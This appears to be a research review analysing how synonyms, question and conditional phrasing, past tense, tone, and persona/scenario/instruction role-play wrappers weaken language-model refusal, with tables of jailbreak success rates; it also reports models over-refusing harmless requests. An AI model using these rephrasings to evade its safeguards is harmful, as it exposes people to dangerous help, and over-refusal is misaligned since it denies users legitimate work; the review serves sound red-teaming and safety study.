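Word choice and grammar can weaken refusal in ordinary prose. In eight open-weight models, replacing one provocative word with a milder synonym lowered refusal of harmful requests by 8 to 23 percentage points, although some of the edits also changed the request itself. Turning commands into questions, especially hypothetical ones, had larger effects, at least when models got ten tries at each request. Tone seems to matter much less than the best-known study of it suggests. Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of rare words.

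### How much difference can one word make?

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added a single harm-related word, unconnected to the request, to the end of 130 harmful prompts that the models had sometimes answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. Ten of the strongest of these words, mostly slurs and sexual terms, also raised Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate by an average of 37 points on harmless prompts that it otherwise almost never refused.

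Replacing a word is closer to a stylistic rewrite. In each prompt, the researchers swapped a word that pushed the model strongly toward refusal for a synonym not associated with harm. As a placebo, they replaced an inert word. Two language models that had not drafted the synonyms then judged whether each edited prompt still made the same request. The table shows ranges across the eight models.

| Prompts | Drop in refusal, all edits (points) | Edits that kept the request, according to each judge | Drop in refusal, edits both judges accepted (points) |
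|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, same edits for every model | 3 to 28 | 61% and 79% | 2 to 16 |
| Harmless, edits chosen for each model | 5 to 29 | 33% and 53% | 5 to 20 |
| Harmful | 8 to 23 | 58% and 71% | 1 to 10 |

Among the accepted edits, replacing an inert word changed refusal by at most 4 points, so trigger words have their own effect. On harmful requests, however, that effect is probably closer to the last column than to the first. About a quarter of the harmful prompts had no harmless synonym for the trigger that kept the meaning. In those prompts the trigger is part of the goal, so no purely stylistic edit can remove it.

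These figures count statements of refusal, even when the model then helped. Harmfulness, measured by a separate classifier, rose by at most 4 points, so refusal can drop by 20 points with very little increase in harmful help.

Most of the drop in refusal came from removing the trigger word. Replacing it with a randomly chosen harmless synonym lowered refusal by 4 to 24 points, and choosing the synonym ranked least provocative lowered it by only another 2 to 8. This fits the suggestion that poems weaken refusal mainly by leaving out explicit words, regardless of what replaces them.

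Unlike triggers, ten words that name a literary or playful style lowered Qwen3.5-4B's refusal of harmful prompts by an average of 19 points compared with neutral words. The model then answered in that style. Words the researchers expected to be reassuring, such as educational and professional ones, did not lower refusal. A poem may likewise lead a model to treat a request as creative writing, but these words changed the kind of answer requested as well as the wording.

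A word's effect also depends on the prompt it appears in. Zhang and colleagues ranked the same vocabulary on two sets of harmless prompts, one that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse and one that it tended to answer. The two rankings correlated at only 0.32. Rankings for different models agreed moderately. A fixed list of trigger words would therefore poorly predict what a particular model will refuse.

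### Single words or whole phrasings?

Models may learn refusal triggers that have nothing to do with harm. For example, a model trained to refuse help with a video of fake testimonials may also become more likely to refuse ordinary requests to make a video. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested this by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful training requests and keep the rest. It calls the harmless remainder a "refusal trigger", which is broader than a lexical trigger because it covers a whole request.

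GPT-4o then reworded each remainder at the three distances described earlier. The table shows how often two models over-refused after training in which refusal examples had a fifth of the total weight. Before that training, the models refused 4% and 22% of the unaltered remainders.

| Version of the harmless remainder | Llama 3 (%) | Llama 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 71.4 | 66.9 |
| Different words, same content | 70.6 | 66.1 |
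| May drop one element | 64.3 | 62.3 |
| May drop several elements | 45.4 | 31.7 |

Changing only the words lowered over-refusal by less than one point. Most of the decline came from dropping content, which changes the goal rather than the style. The synonym experiment may have shown a larger effect because Zhang and colleagues targeted the most provocative word in each prompt, whereas here GPT-4o had already removed the explicitly harmful words. Rewording seems to have little effect unless it removes a strong trigger.

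The same study used the harmless remainders to reduce refusals of harmless requests. After training on refusals and about 22,000 ordinary instructions, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. With 248 harmless remainders in place of the ordinary instructions, it refused 1%, but the attack success rate (ASR) on one benchmark of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The study detected refusals by keywords, so these figures are rough.

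Length and complicated syntax might also be triggers, and poems often have both. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful text without the hate, a harmless task that involves offensive material. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32% across models and datasets. The refused texts were generally more toxic, and texts that targeted people by nationality made up 1.6 times their expected share of refusals.

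Neither length nor syntactic complexity consistently predicted refusal. Im and colleagues measured complexity by counting clauses and by parse depth, the number of levels in a sentence's grammatical structure. One model might refuse slightly shorter texts and another slightly longer ones, but the distributions largely overlapped.

This is evidence against a general tendency to refuse long or complex input. It is weaker evidence about poems, because the researchers compared different texts instead of writing a simple and a complex version of each. Every prompt also used the same short instruction, so only the quoted material varied. And a feature that does not cause refusals of harmless tasks might still prevent refusals of harmful ones.

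### Has anyone isolated rare words?

Apparently not. The studies that come closest change rarity together with something else.

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) rewrote 440 harmful instructions in 20 ways, applying one change at a time. The changes included slang, uncommon dialects, misspellings and technical terms. Across more than 50 models, the share of instructions fulfilled varied significantly with the rewrite. Zhang and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that technical terms make models more compliant. But a technical term differs from the everyday word in several ways. It is usually rarer and more precise, it suggests that the user is an expert, and it may replace a word that triggers refusal.

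The evidence on scientific language has a similar problem. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language* (Ge, Kirtane and colleagues, 2025) reported that many models are vulnerable to requests in academic style, but the prompts also included supposed scientific arguments, author names and publication venues. Prompts with names and venues were more effective on some models, and that effect has little to do with vocabulary.

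The most direct evidence on rarity comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measured how far each of 71,583 words moved Qwen3.5-4B's activations toward refusal. A word's frequency, length and number of tokens together explained 17% of the variation. The model's numerical representation of the word, which also reflects its meaning, explained 53%. Rarity is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that some words provoke refusal. However, the researchers added words with different meanings to prompts instead of replacing common words with rare synonyms.

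Research on grammar offers a better design. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones when the words are rarer. It generates common-word and rare-word versions by the same procedure, so the procedure cannot explain the difference between them. The common-word version also serves as a placebo. Six of seven base models scored lower on it than on the original benchmark, with a median drop of 1.6 points, even though both use common words. The study also concludes that the effect of word frequency is not explained by rare words forming less natural combinations.

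An equivalent test of refusal would leave the important nouns alone and vary the other words:

- Original: "Give me a recipe for a loaf of white bread."
- Common synonym: "Get me a recipe for a loaf of white bread."
- Rare and formal: "Furnish me with a recipe for a loaf of white bread."
- Rare and informal: "Rustle me up a recipe for a loaf of white bread."

The common synonym is the placebo. "Furnish" is stiffer than "give" as well as rarer, so using two rare versions helps separate the effect of rarity from that of tone. In a harmful request, all four versions would keep the explicit terms, so a missing trigger word could not explain any difference between them.

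### The past tense in 2024

Changing a request to the past tense was one of the first simple rewordings shown to weaken refusal in leading models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested it on 100 harmful requests in 2024. The attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4o was 1% for direct requests, 57% with a single past-tense rewording, and 88% when up to 20 rewordings of each request were tried.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

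1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If every attempt had the same 10% chance of success, 88% of requests would succeed at least once in 20 attempts. At GPT-4o's rate of 57% per attempt, virtually all would, yet 12 of the 100 requests failed all 20 times. Some requests must therefore have been much less likely to succeed than others. For most models, success was lowest for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such requests contain more conspicuous words. If so, those words can trigger refusal even after the tense has changed.

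They repeated the experiment in the future tense, using the same rewriting model and number of attempts. This is the closest the study comes to a control for the effect of rewriting itself.

| Model | ASR, direct request (%) | ASR, future tense, best of 20 (%) | ASR, past tense, best of 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 11 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 5 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 25 | 74 |
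| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 59 | 74 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 56 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 61 | 88 |

For GPT-4o, the future tense also produced 60 of the 87 points, so most of the increase was not specific to the past tense. Nearly all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's increase was specific to the past tense. The results also depended heavily on the judge. The figures above used GPT-4, but with Llama-3 70B as the judge, the past-tense rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude.

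Some of the successes were not very useful, because the o1 models often gave general information, such as advice on how to write an article, when the original request was for the article itself.

With the smallest amount of the past-tense refusal training described earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an ASR of 24% and over-refusal of 6%. That is a fairly good trade-off compared with 27% and 19% for Llama-3 8B, which had no such training. The experiment tested only past-tense requests, the form used in training, so it can't show whether the training would also help against other kinds of indirect request.

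### Was it the tense or the question?

The 2024 rewordings turned commands into questions and also moved them into the past tense. Klerings and colleagues separated the two changes by adding questions in the present tense. They also tested conditional requests, which ask about a hypothetical case, and nominalized requests, which replace the main verb with a noun, as in "the baking of a loaf".

The conditional was the most effective form for all 16 models. Counting a request as a success if any of ten tries worked, it raised the attack success rate over plain commands by 15 points for Tulu-3 70B and 71 points for Apertus 8B. For Gemma-2 2B, the increase was 60 points with ten tries but only 24 with one.

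To test whether training data causes this, they trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each starting from the pretrained model. One was trained with no safety examples, one with safety examples phrased as commands, and one with them phrased in varied grammatical forms.

| Form of the harmful request | ASR, no safety examples (%) | ASR, commands only (%) | ASR, varied forms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
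| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Present-tense question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Future-tense question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |
| Nominalized | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Past-tense question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |

In the model trained on commands, the question form alone raised the ASR by 38 points. The past tense added another 20, while the future tense added only 2. Much of the effect attributed to tense in 2024 may therefore have come from phrasing the request as a question.

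Klerings and colleagues attribute the weakness to training data in which most prompts are commands. In the data for three open model families, 59 to 87% of user prompts ended in a command. The third column of results supports this explanation, since varied safety examples nearly eliminated the differences between question forms. But the first column suggests that the data can't be the whole explanation. Without any safety examples, the model still answered far more past-tense questions than commands, and changing a question from present to past tense still added 17 points. Answering a question about how something happens may be easier for a model than carrying out an order.

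However, the varied training weakened the model's refusal of harmful commands, which went from never succeeding to succeeding 23% of the time. The researchers suspect this happened because the varied set contained fewer refusals of commands, while most of the other training data still rewarded following them. Adding varied examples without removing the commands might avoid the problem, but they didn't test this.

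The conditional also reduces refusal of harmless requests. When requests were phrased as commands, Gemma-2 2B refused all 100 harmful ones and 25 of 100 harmless ones on similar topics. When they were phrased in the conditional, it refused 76 of the harmful requests and 8 of the harmless ones. Refusal fell by 24 points on harmful requests and 17 on harmless ones, so only 7 points of the drop are specific to harm. This may be an underestimate, because the model probably refused some harmful commands so strongly that it would still refuse them after a sizable weakening.

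Nor do questions always bring more harmful help. In the five-form study, indirect questions halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful compliance.

### Does tense still matter in newer models?

Tense mattered in the leading models of late 2025. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 harmful requests about situations in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and tampering with electricity meters, and put each into English and Hausa and into four time frames. Across both languages and three models, the share of unsafe responses was 60.0% for requests set in the present, 84.4% for the past and 42.8% for the future. The table gives the English results.

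| Model | Unsafe, present (%) | Unsafe, past (%) | Unsafe, future (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3 | 83.3 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 85.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3 | 91.7 | 58.3 |

The future tense made models safer in Said and Sani's study but less safe in the 2024 study, probably because the baselines differed. The 2024 study compared future-tense questions with direct requests that were mostly commands, so the question form may also have helped the future-tense versions get past refusals. Said and Sani's present-tense requests were already phrased as "how to" questions, so their future-tense versions did not have that advantage.

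Crossing language with tense also makes it possible to measure their interaction. For GPT-5.1, the past tense raised the unsafe rate by 45 points in English but by only 15 in Hausa, from 70% to 85%, so the interaction is 15 − 45 = −30 points. Said and Sani had asked whether the two changes together might be worse than the sum of their separate effects. For this model, the combined effect was much smaller than the sum, because Hausa had already weakened refusal so much that the past tense had little left to add.

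The absolute rates should be interpreted with some caution. The 60% unsafe rate for direct questions is far above the near-zero rates in the 2024 study, perhaps because models treat matters like cheating in exams more leniently than the harms in older benchmarks. The rewordings also specified periods such as the last five years or the next ten. Answers about the future are predictions, which may contain less usable detail whether or not the model is being careful. Tests of tense on models released in 2026 are hard to find, apart from those on small or older open-weight models.

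### Eleven tones

*Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) is the main study of tone. Panda and Rai put 512 harmful requests from three datasets into 11 tones and sent them to 16 models. Some versions placed the request inside a fixed template, and others were free rewrites by GPT-4.1, which also judged the responses. They found that changing the style raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points.

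The results for single tones are much less dramatic. On HarmBench, one of the three datasets, the original wording had an average ASR of 10.4%, and only three tones exceeded it. Panda and Rai also report how many unsafe responses were new, meaning the original wording had not produced one, so readers can calculate how many of the original unsafe responses disappeared.

| Tone | ASR on HarmBench (%) | Newly unsafe (points) | No longer unsafe (points, calculated) |
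|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Fearful | 13.2 | 9.7 | 6.9 |
| Compassionate | 12.2 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Sad | 9.8 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Polite | 7.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Flattering | 7.3 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Pleading | 4.7 | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| Angry | 4.4 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Threatening | 2.8 | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| Scolding | 2.7 | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3 | 1.2 | 9.3 |

A curious tone therefore had a net effect of about 3 points, and hostile tones made models safer. Oddly, every tone, including those most effective at weakening refusal, eliminated more than half of the original unsafe responses. Rewording may flip many responses from safe to unsafe and vice versa, or the rewritten requests may have lost something that the models had been responding to. A control that reworded requests without changing their tone would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't have one.

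Comparing the tones with each other is more informative than comparing them with the original, because all the tones went through the same rewriting process. Curious, fearful and compassionate wording also ranked at or near the top on the multilingual dataset. These tones can imply an innocent purpose, whereas a threatening tone does not. But purpose is arguably part of a request's content, so some of this difference may not be due to tone itself.

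### Where the 57 points come from

The figure comes from one model on one dataset. Llama-3.2-3B's score on HarmBench rose from 7.0% with the original wording to 64.5% with the free rewrites. Panda and Rai don't define this score, but it can't be an average over tones, because it averages 36.1% on HarmBench across all 16 models, while the most effective single tone reached only 13.8%.

The score makes sense if a request counts as a success when any of the 11 tones gets an unsafe answer. It would then have to fall between the rate for the most successful single tone, 13.8%, and the sum of the rates for all 11 tones, 81.0%. Panda and Rai also write that "at least one linguistic style" can get past a model's safeguards. The table compares the averages over all 16 models.

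| Dataset | Original wording (%) | Average single tone (%) | Free rewrites, headline score (%) | After neutralization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9 | 4.7 | 28.8 | 7.6 |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1 | 11.3 | 48.7 | 5.7 |
| HarmBench | 10.4 | 7.4 | 36.1 | 11.0 |

On all three datasets, the average single tone had a lower ASR than the original wording. If the headline score counts any success in 11 attempts, it gives the tones 11 chances per request and the original wording only one. Eleven independent attempts that each succeeded 7.4% of the time would produce at least one success for 57% of requests, so a score of 36.1% could occur even if tone had no effect. A fair comparison would test the tones against 11 neutral paraphrases of each request.

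An any-of-11 score is still useful for measuring risk, since a determined user can try several wordings, but it can't show that tone causes the difference.

### Does neutralizing the style help?

As a defense, Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite each toned request in a neutral style before it reached the target model. This in effect ablates all tone at once. Llama-3.3-70B's score on HarmBench fell from 63.0% to 14.0%, close to the 10.5% for the original wording, and the average over all models fell from 36.1% to 11.0%.

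Panda and Rai take such drops as causal evidence that style matters, not just paraphrasing. But they also don't say how they scored the neutralized requests, and that affects how much of the drop is due to tone. If they scored one neutral version of each request, most of the drop could come from having one chance instead of 11, and a single neutral version would have succeeded only slightly less often than the average single tone. If they scored 11 neutral versions, the defense looks more impressive, but those versions were probably so alike that they counted as only a few distinct attempts.

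The JailbreakHub results suggest that the rewriting model itself also had a large effect on the ASR. Neutralized requests had an ASR of 5.7%, far below the 32.1% for the original wording. Removing an added tone should lower the ASR only to the original rate, so GPT-4.1 must have removed something else, possibly manipulative text already in the originals or part of the harmful request itself. Running the original requests through the same neutralizer would measure this effect, and people could check whether the neutral versions still made the same request.

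A developer who only wants fewer harmful answers may not need to know why neutralization works, but does need to know how it affects harmless requests, which Panda and Rai didn't test. Suppose someone writes, "My father died last week, and I'd like to bake the white loaf he used to make. Can you give me a recipe?" A neutralizer might pass on only "Give me a recipe for a loaf of white bread". The recipe would be just as good, but the reply would ignore the user's loss.

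Neutralization might also increase over-refusal. Gemma-2 2B refused 25% of borderline harmless requests when they were phrased as commands and 8% when they were phrased as conditionals, so a neutralizer that turned tentative questions into plain commands could cause refusals that the original wording would have avoided. An experimenter could test this by sending harmless requests in all 11 tones to the same models, with and without the neutralizer, and counting the refusals.

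## What do roles and fictional scenarios add?

A role or a scenario by itself weakens refusal only slightly, but combining several such components has a large effect. The best evidence comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, who tested every combination of a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. Their scenarios are professional and historical settings rather than stories, and controlled tests of fiction alone are hard to find.

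### Eight versions of each request

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four role-play wrappers, blocks of text that surround a request. The persona comes first and gives the model a job and an assignment. The scenario describes a situation and places the request inside it, in quotation marks. The closing instructions set a task, rules and a format for the answer. For a white bread recipe, the persona could be a food historian, the scenario a village bakery, and the instructions a demand for exact quantities.

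Including or omitting each component gives 2³ = 8 versions. The harmful requests, 257 from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, each had a hand-written harmless counterpart. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen3-14B with its reasoning turned off. Language models labeled each answer given the original request but not the wrapper.

The table shows the results on harmful requests for the first three models, averaged over both benchmarks and all four wrappers.

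| Components present | Harmful compliance (%) | Refusal (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 | 9.0 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| Instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 | 9.0 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 | 8.8 |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 |

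Each component alone raised harmful compliance by at most 13 points, but any two together brought it to at least 50%. All eight versions kept the exact wording of the request, so missing trigger words can't explain any of the increase, though they may explain much of the effect of verse.

Added alone, the scenario lowered refusal by 14.0 points and the instructions lowered it by 13.4. Nearly all the refusals lost with the instructions became harmful compliance, while more than half of those lost with the scenario became "other" responses, which are neither refusals nor harmful help. An experimenter who counted only refusals would therefore rate the two as about equally dangerous.

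Because each effect depends on what else is present, there is no single correct way to divide the total among the components. One reasonable way is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a component's effect over every order in which someone could add the components. The persona comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its value is

(2 × 3.7 + 24.5 + 31.2 + 2 × 14.4) / 6 ≈ 15 points

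The persona adds 3.7 points on its own, 24.5 when only the instructions are present, 31.2 when only the scenario is present, and 14.4 when both are. This measure assigns about 24 points to the scenario and about 27 to the instructions, so no component accounts for as much as half of the 66-point total.

### The effects across all four models

Chowdhury and colleagues report effects with Qwen3-14B included, and they calculated the 95% intervals by resampling the requests 5,000 times. The last two columns show how much doubtful labels could change each effect.

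| Effect on harmful compliance | Estimate (points) | 95% interval | Bounds if "other" labels can change | Bounds if uncertain labels can change too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario added to instructions | +38.4 | 36.8 to 40.1 | 30.3 to 47.7 | 9.9 to 57.2 |
| Instructions added to scenario | +53.7 | 51.9 to 55.4 | 38.3 to 63.0 | 17.9 to 66.1 |
| Persona added to both | +12.4 | 10.8 to 14.0 | 3.1 to 26.0 | −26.5 to 46.3 |
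| Interaction of scenario and instructions, no persona | +35.0 | 32.9 to 37.0 | 11.4 to 51.8 | −10.2 to 64.4 |
| Interaction of scenario and instructions, with persona | −9.2 | −11.4 to −6.9 | −41.8 to 12.4 | −76.3 to 53.5 |

Subtracting the interaction of +35.0 from each of the first two effects gives the effect of that component in isolation:

Scenario alone = 38.4 − 35.0 ≈ 3 points

Instructions alone = 53.7 − 35.0 ≈ 19 points

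An experimenter would therefore find that adding the scenario to plain requests has almost no effect, but that removing it from requests that also have the instructions makes a 38-point difference.

The four-model averages also hide a large difference between Qwen3-14B and the other models. Comparing them with the three-model averages implies that for Qwen3-14B, the instructions alone raised harmful compliance by about 37 points, while the scenario alone lowered it by about 3. In the other three models, the instructions alone raised it by an average of 12.5 points and the scenario alone by 5.4. Because Qwen3-14B is the only model in the published ablation of poetic devices, this difference is another reason to be careful about generalizing from that experiment.

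When the persona is present, the interaction between the scenario and the instructions is slightly negative. In the first three models, adding either one to the persona raised harmful compliance by about 33 points, and adding both raised it by 62.5, slightly less than the sum. The persona seems to provide part of the strengthening effect that the scenario and the instructions otherwise have on each other. Harmful compliance also has less room to rise, since it averages 83% across the four models when all three components are present.

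### How much could the labels change these results?

The judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses (16%) as uncertain, including 8,001 that they had labeled as harmful compliance. To see how much this matters, Chowdhury and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds. They first counted every "other" response as harmful or not, whichever moved the effect further, and then did the same with the uncertain responses.

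In the worst case for label errors, the persona effect falls from +12.4 to −26.5 points, so the persona might add nothing to the other two components, or might even make the model safer. The narrow 95% interval doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the uncertainty from sampling requests. The bounds on an interaction are even wider, because it involves four versions instead of two and label errors in each can add up.

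The worst case is improbable, since the judges would have to err in opposite directions in the two versions. But the persona effect would disappear after about a third of the shift from its estimate to its lower bound (12.4 of 38.9 points), and the interaction without a persona would disappear after about three quarters of its shift. Adding the scenario to the instructions, or the instructions to the scenario, still has an effect however the doubtful responses are relabeled. Those two results are fairly secure, unless the judges also made many errors that they didn't mark as uncertain. There was no representative human check of the labels.

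The wrappers themselves probably caused some of the harmful answers. In a separate run on AdvBench with two of the four wrappers, versions with the scenario and instructions got harmful answers to 32 to 43% of the harmless counterparts, depending on the model, and to 74 to 96% of the harmful requests. The difference of 42 to 54 points depends on the request being harmful.

### The before-and-after comparison

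The paper's most dramatic figures come from another experiment, which compared plain and fully wrapped versions of 520 AdvBench and 400 HarmBench requests. Depending on the model and benchmark, models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain requests and 0% to 10.4% of the wrapped ones. But for Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain prompts also included a system message (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) describing the model as a helpful assistant. The wrapped prompts had no such message, so the comparison mixes the effect of role-play with the effect of removing the message.

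Gemma's prompt format doesn't allow system messages, so its two versions differed only in the wrapper. Its refusal rate on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%, so the missing system message probably doesn't explain most of the drop in the other models. The factorial experiment avoids this problem because it treats the system message the same way in all eight versions.

The two experiments also measured refusal differently. Gemma refused 52.7% of plain AdvBench requests in the before-and-after comparison and 98.8% in the factorial experiment. The factorial experiment used only about half of the AdvBench requests, but the labeling method is the more likely cause of the gap. For Gemma, the before-and-after comparison used a keyword screen, which can count a long refusal as an answer if it contains several phrases typical of instructions, as a refusal that suggests safe alternatives might.

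Reasoning gave little protection. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B's harmful compliance on fully wrapped requests was 91.6% on AdvBench and 88.6% on HarmBench, compared with 97.4% and 88.9% with it off. Reasoning might help more with poems, where restating the request could bring back trigger words, than with these role-play prompts, which already contain them.

### Is this an effect of fiction?

The four wrappers involve academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and a historical case study. They contain some invented details, but none includes a request for a story. Each gives the request a professional excuse, which is closer to a stated justification than to a fictional scenario in the usual sense.

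The small effect of the scenario alone is therefore poor evidence about whether stories weaken refusal. But it is a reason to doubt studies that attribute a drop in refusal to "fiction" when their prompts also specified what the answer must contain. For example, a request for a scene with a detailed, realistic procedure combines a fictional setting with a demand for detail, and the demand may matter more.

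The closing instructions also change more than style. They set a task and a format, which partly changes what the user wants, so a model may supply more harmful detail because the user asked for more. The experiment also has no placebo, such as a neutral passage of the same length, so some of the effect of combining components could come from surrounding the request with more text of any kind.

### Success rates from a red-teaming exercise

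In red teaming, people try to get unsafe behavior from a model to expose its weaknesses. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) analyzes an exercise in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. The 1,364 conversations covered nine tasks, from eliciting biased text to extracting a hidden word, and 185 attempts succeeded. The researchers labeled the techniques used in each conversation by hand.

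Role-play and fictional scenarios form one family in their taxonomy. Of the 696 conversations that used it, 105 succeeded (15.1%), compared with 80 of the 668 that didn't (12.0%). This 3.1-point difference could be chance (*p* ≈ 0.09, treating the conversations as independent). The 668 include conversations that used other techniques. Of the 110 that used no technique, only 7 succeeded (6.4%), less than half the rate with role-play or fiction.

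Even a large difference wouldn't identify the cause. The 1,254 conversations with at least one technique carry 2,347 family labels, so role-play often appeared alongside other families. A success rate for those conversations, like the result for a complete wrapper, reflects all the components together, and the effect of role-play can't be isolated. The family also combines three things that an ablation would need to separate: a role for the model, a harmless-seeming context such as research, and fiction. Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers mostly belong to the first two.

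The students also chose their own techniques. One task had a success rate of 48%, so any technique they used often on that task would look effective. Conversations averaged about three attacking prompts, and a student whose first attempt failed may have switched to role-play, which would make role-play look less effective. The factorial experiment avoided both problems because it tested every request with every combination.

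### Roles and purposes that increase refusal

A role can also make a model refuse more. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four leading models to use rhetorical fallacies, such as attacking the speaker instead of the argument, to respond to 80 claims. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused, but the other two models' refusal rates changed greatly with the framing.

| Framing | Refusal, Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | Refusal, GPT-5.5 (%) |
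|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6 | 32.8 |
| Educational role for the model | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Political purpose claimed by the user | 85.2 | 100.0 |
| Stated intent to manipulate | 66.2 | 99.9 |

The educational role nearly eliminated refusal, but it also changed the answers. In each of the four models, at least 89% of the answers named the fallacy they contained, which makes them better teaching examples but less useful for deception. Kanke points out that the framings varied the role, the output format and the stated intent together, so the table can't show which of these mattered.

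*Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* describes a test that comes closer to changing only the stated purpose. In three runs, four Claude and Gemini models were asked to rewrite 100 harmful queries as harmless ones. Mentioning safety research made some of the models refuse this harmless task more often. Personas can also make refusal more likely. In the study of over-refusal by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, a Muslim persona multiplied the odds of refusal by about 3.7 relative to the reference persona, and a Jewish persona by about 2.9.

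Whether a role weakens or strengthens refusal therefore seems to depend on what the role implies about the request. All four wrappers in the factorial experiment implied a legitimate professional purpose, so their persona effects may not apply to roles that don't, such as a pirate or a village baker.

### Has anyone tested fiction alone?

The closest experiments on harmful requests combine fiction with another task. Bisconti and colleagues predicted that stories with an analysis task would weaken refusal more than fictional prose would, but the 71.3% attack success rate they reported is for the stories with the task. Galisai and colleagues' humanities benchmark included cyberpunk retellings, but PC Gamer reported that these were also part of a text for the model to analyze.

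*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a claim that events were real rather than fictional. Eight models acted out crimes in what their prompts described as a simulation, and were then asked questions about a log of their own actions. With no further claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer in 4.5% of runs. The rate rose to 73.2% when the prompt stated that a user had acted on the plan in the real world, that complete evidence existed, and that the answers would help to assign responsibility.

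Six other models never refused, whatever the prompt claimed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 91.8% of the time even without the added claims. Claiming that a scenario is real may therefore strongly affect one model and have no effect on another. But the 73.2% figure combines claims about reality with a claim about responsibility, and it includes answers in an invalid format. The questions were also about past actions, not requests for harmful help.

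For harmless creative requests, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, describes several harmless prompts that were refused. Some worked when the researchers tried again, and others only after they stated that the content was fictitious. Since trying again was sometimes enough, the statement may not be why the others worked.

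Asking for a story doesn't guarantee an answer. In records of real use, *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) found that models refused about 23% of users' explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the others. Without nonfiction versions of the same prompts, we can't tell from these rates whether the story format helped get an answer. The question also matters for ordinary users, because people often use chatbots for fiction. In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), 35% of about 573,000 English conversations contained words such as "story", "scene" or "script", although "script" can also refer to computer code.

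A controlled test could keep the roles and the answer the same and change only whether the situation is invented:

- "A baker I know is teaching an apprentice. Write out the recipe for a loaf of white bread that she should give him."
- "A baker in my novel is teaching an apprentice. Write out the recipe for a loaf of white bread that she should give him."

A third version could ask for a scene in which the baker hands over the recipe. Comparing it with the second version would separate the effect of a fictional setting from the effect of a fictional answer, which may leave out the quantities.

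The harmless half of such a test needs borderline requests that models sometimes refuse. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), six models refused only 0.07% of prompts about restricted books, so a test using those prompts would have almost no refusals for a fictional framing to prevent.

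## What changes inside the model when the style changes?

A model that answers a restyled harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and still not refused. For role-play, the evidence favors the second explanation. In three open-weight models, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong over the request itself but became weak where the answer begins. For verse, the main study measured only attention. Attention differs greatly between poems and prose, but this reveals little about whether the model detects the harm.

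### Activations, probes and the refusal direction

Each layer of a language model updates the activations for every token. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers often train a probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, describes probes as lightweight classifiers, often logistic regressions, that predict a property of the text from the activations. If a probe can distinguish prompts about bread from prompts about cheese, the activations contain information about the topic, but the model may not use it.

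A direction is a simpler tool. Researchers average the activations for many harmful requests and for many harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* linked one such direction to refusal in 2024. That study also used a quick measure of refusal, the probability that the response starts with a token typical of refusals, such as "I". Because the first token is such a strong sign of whether the model will refuse, many later studies examine the activations just before it, at the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn.

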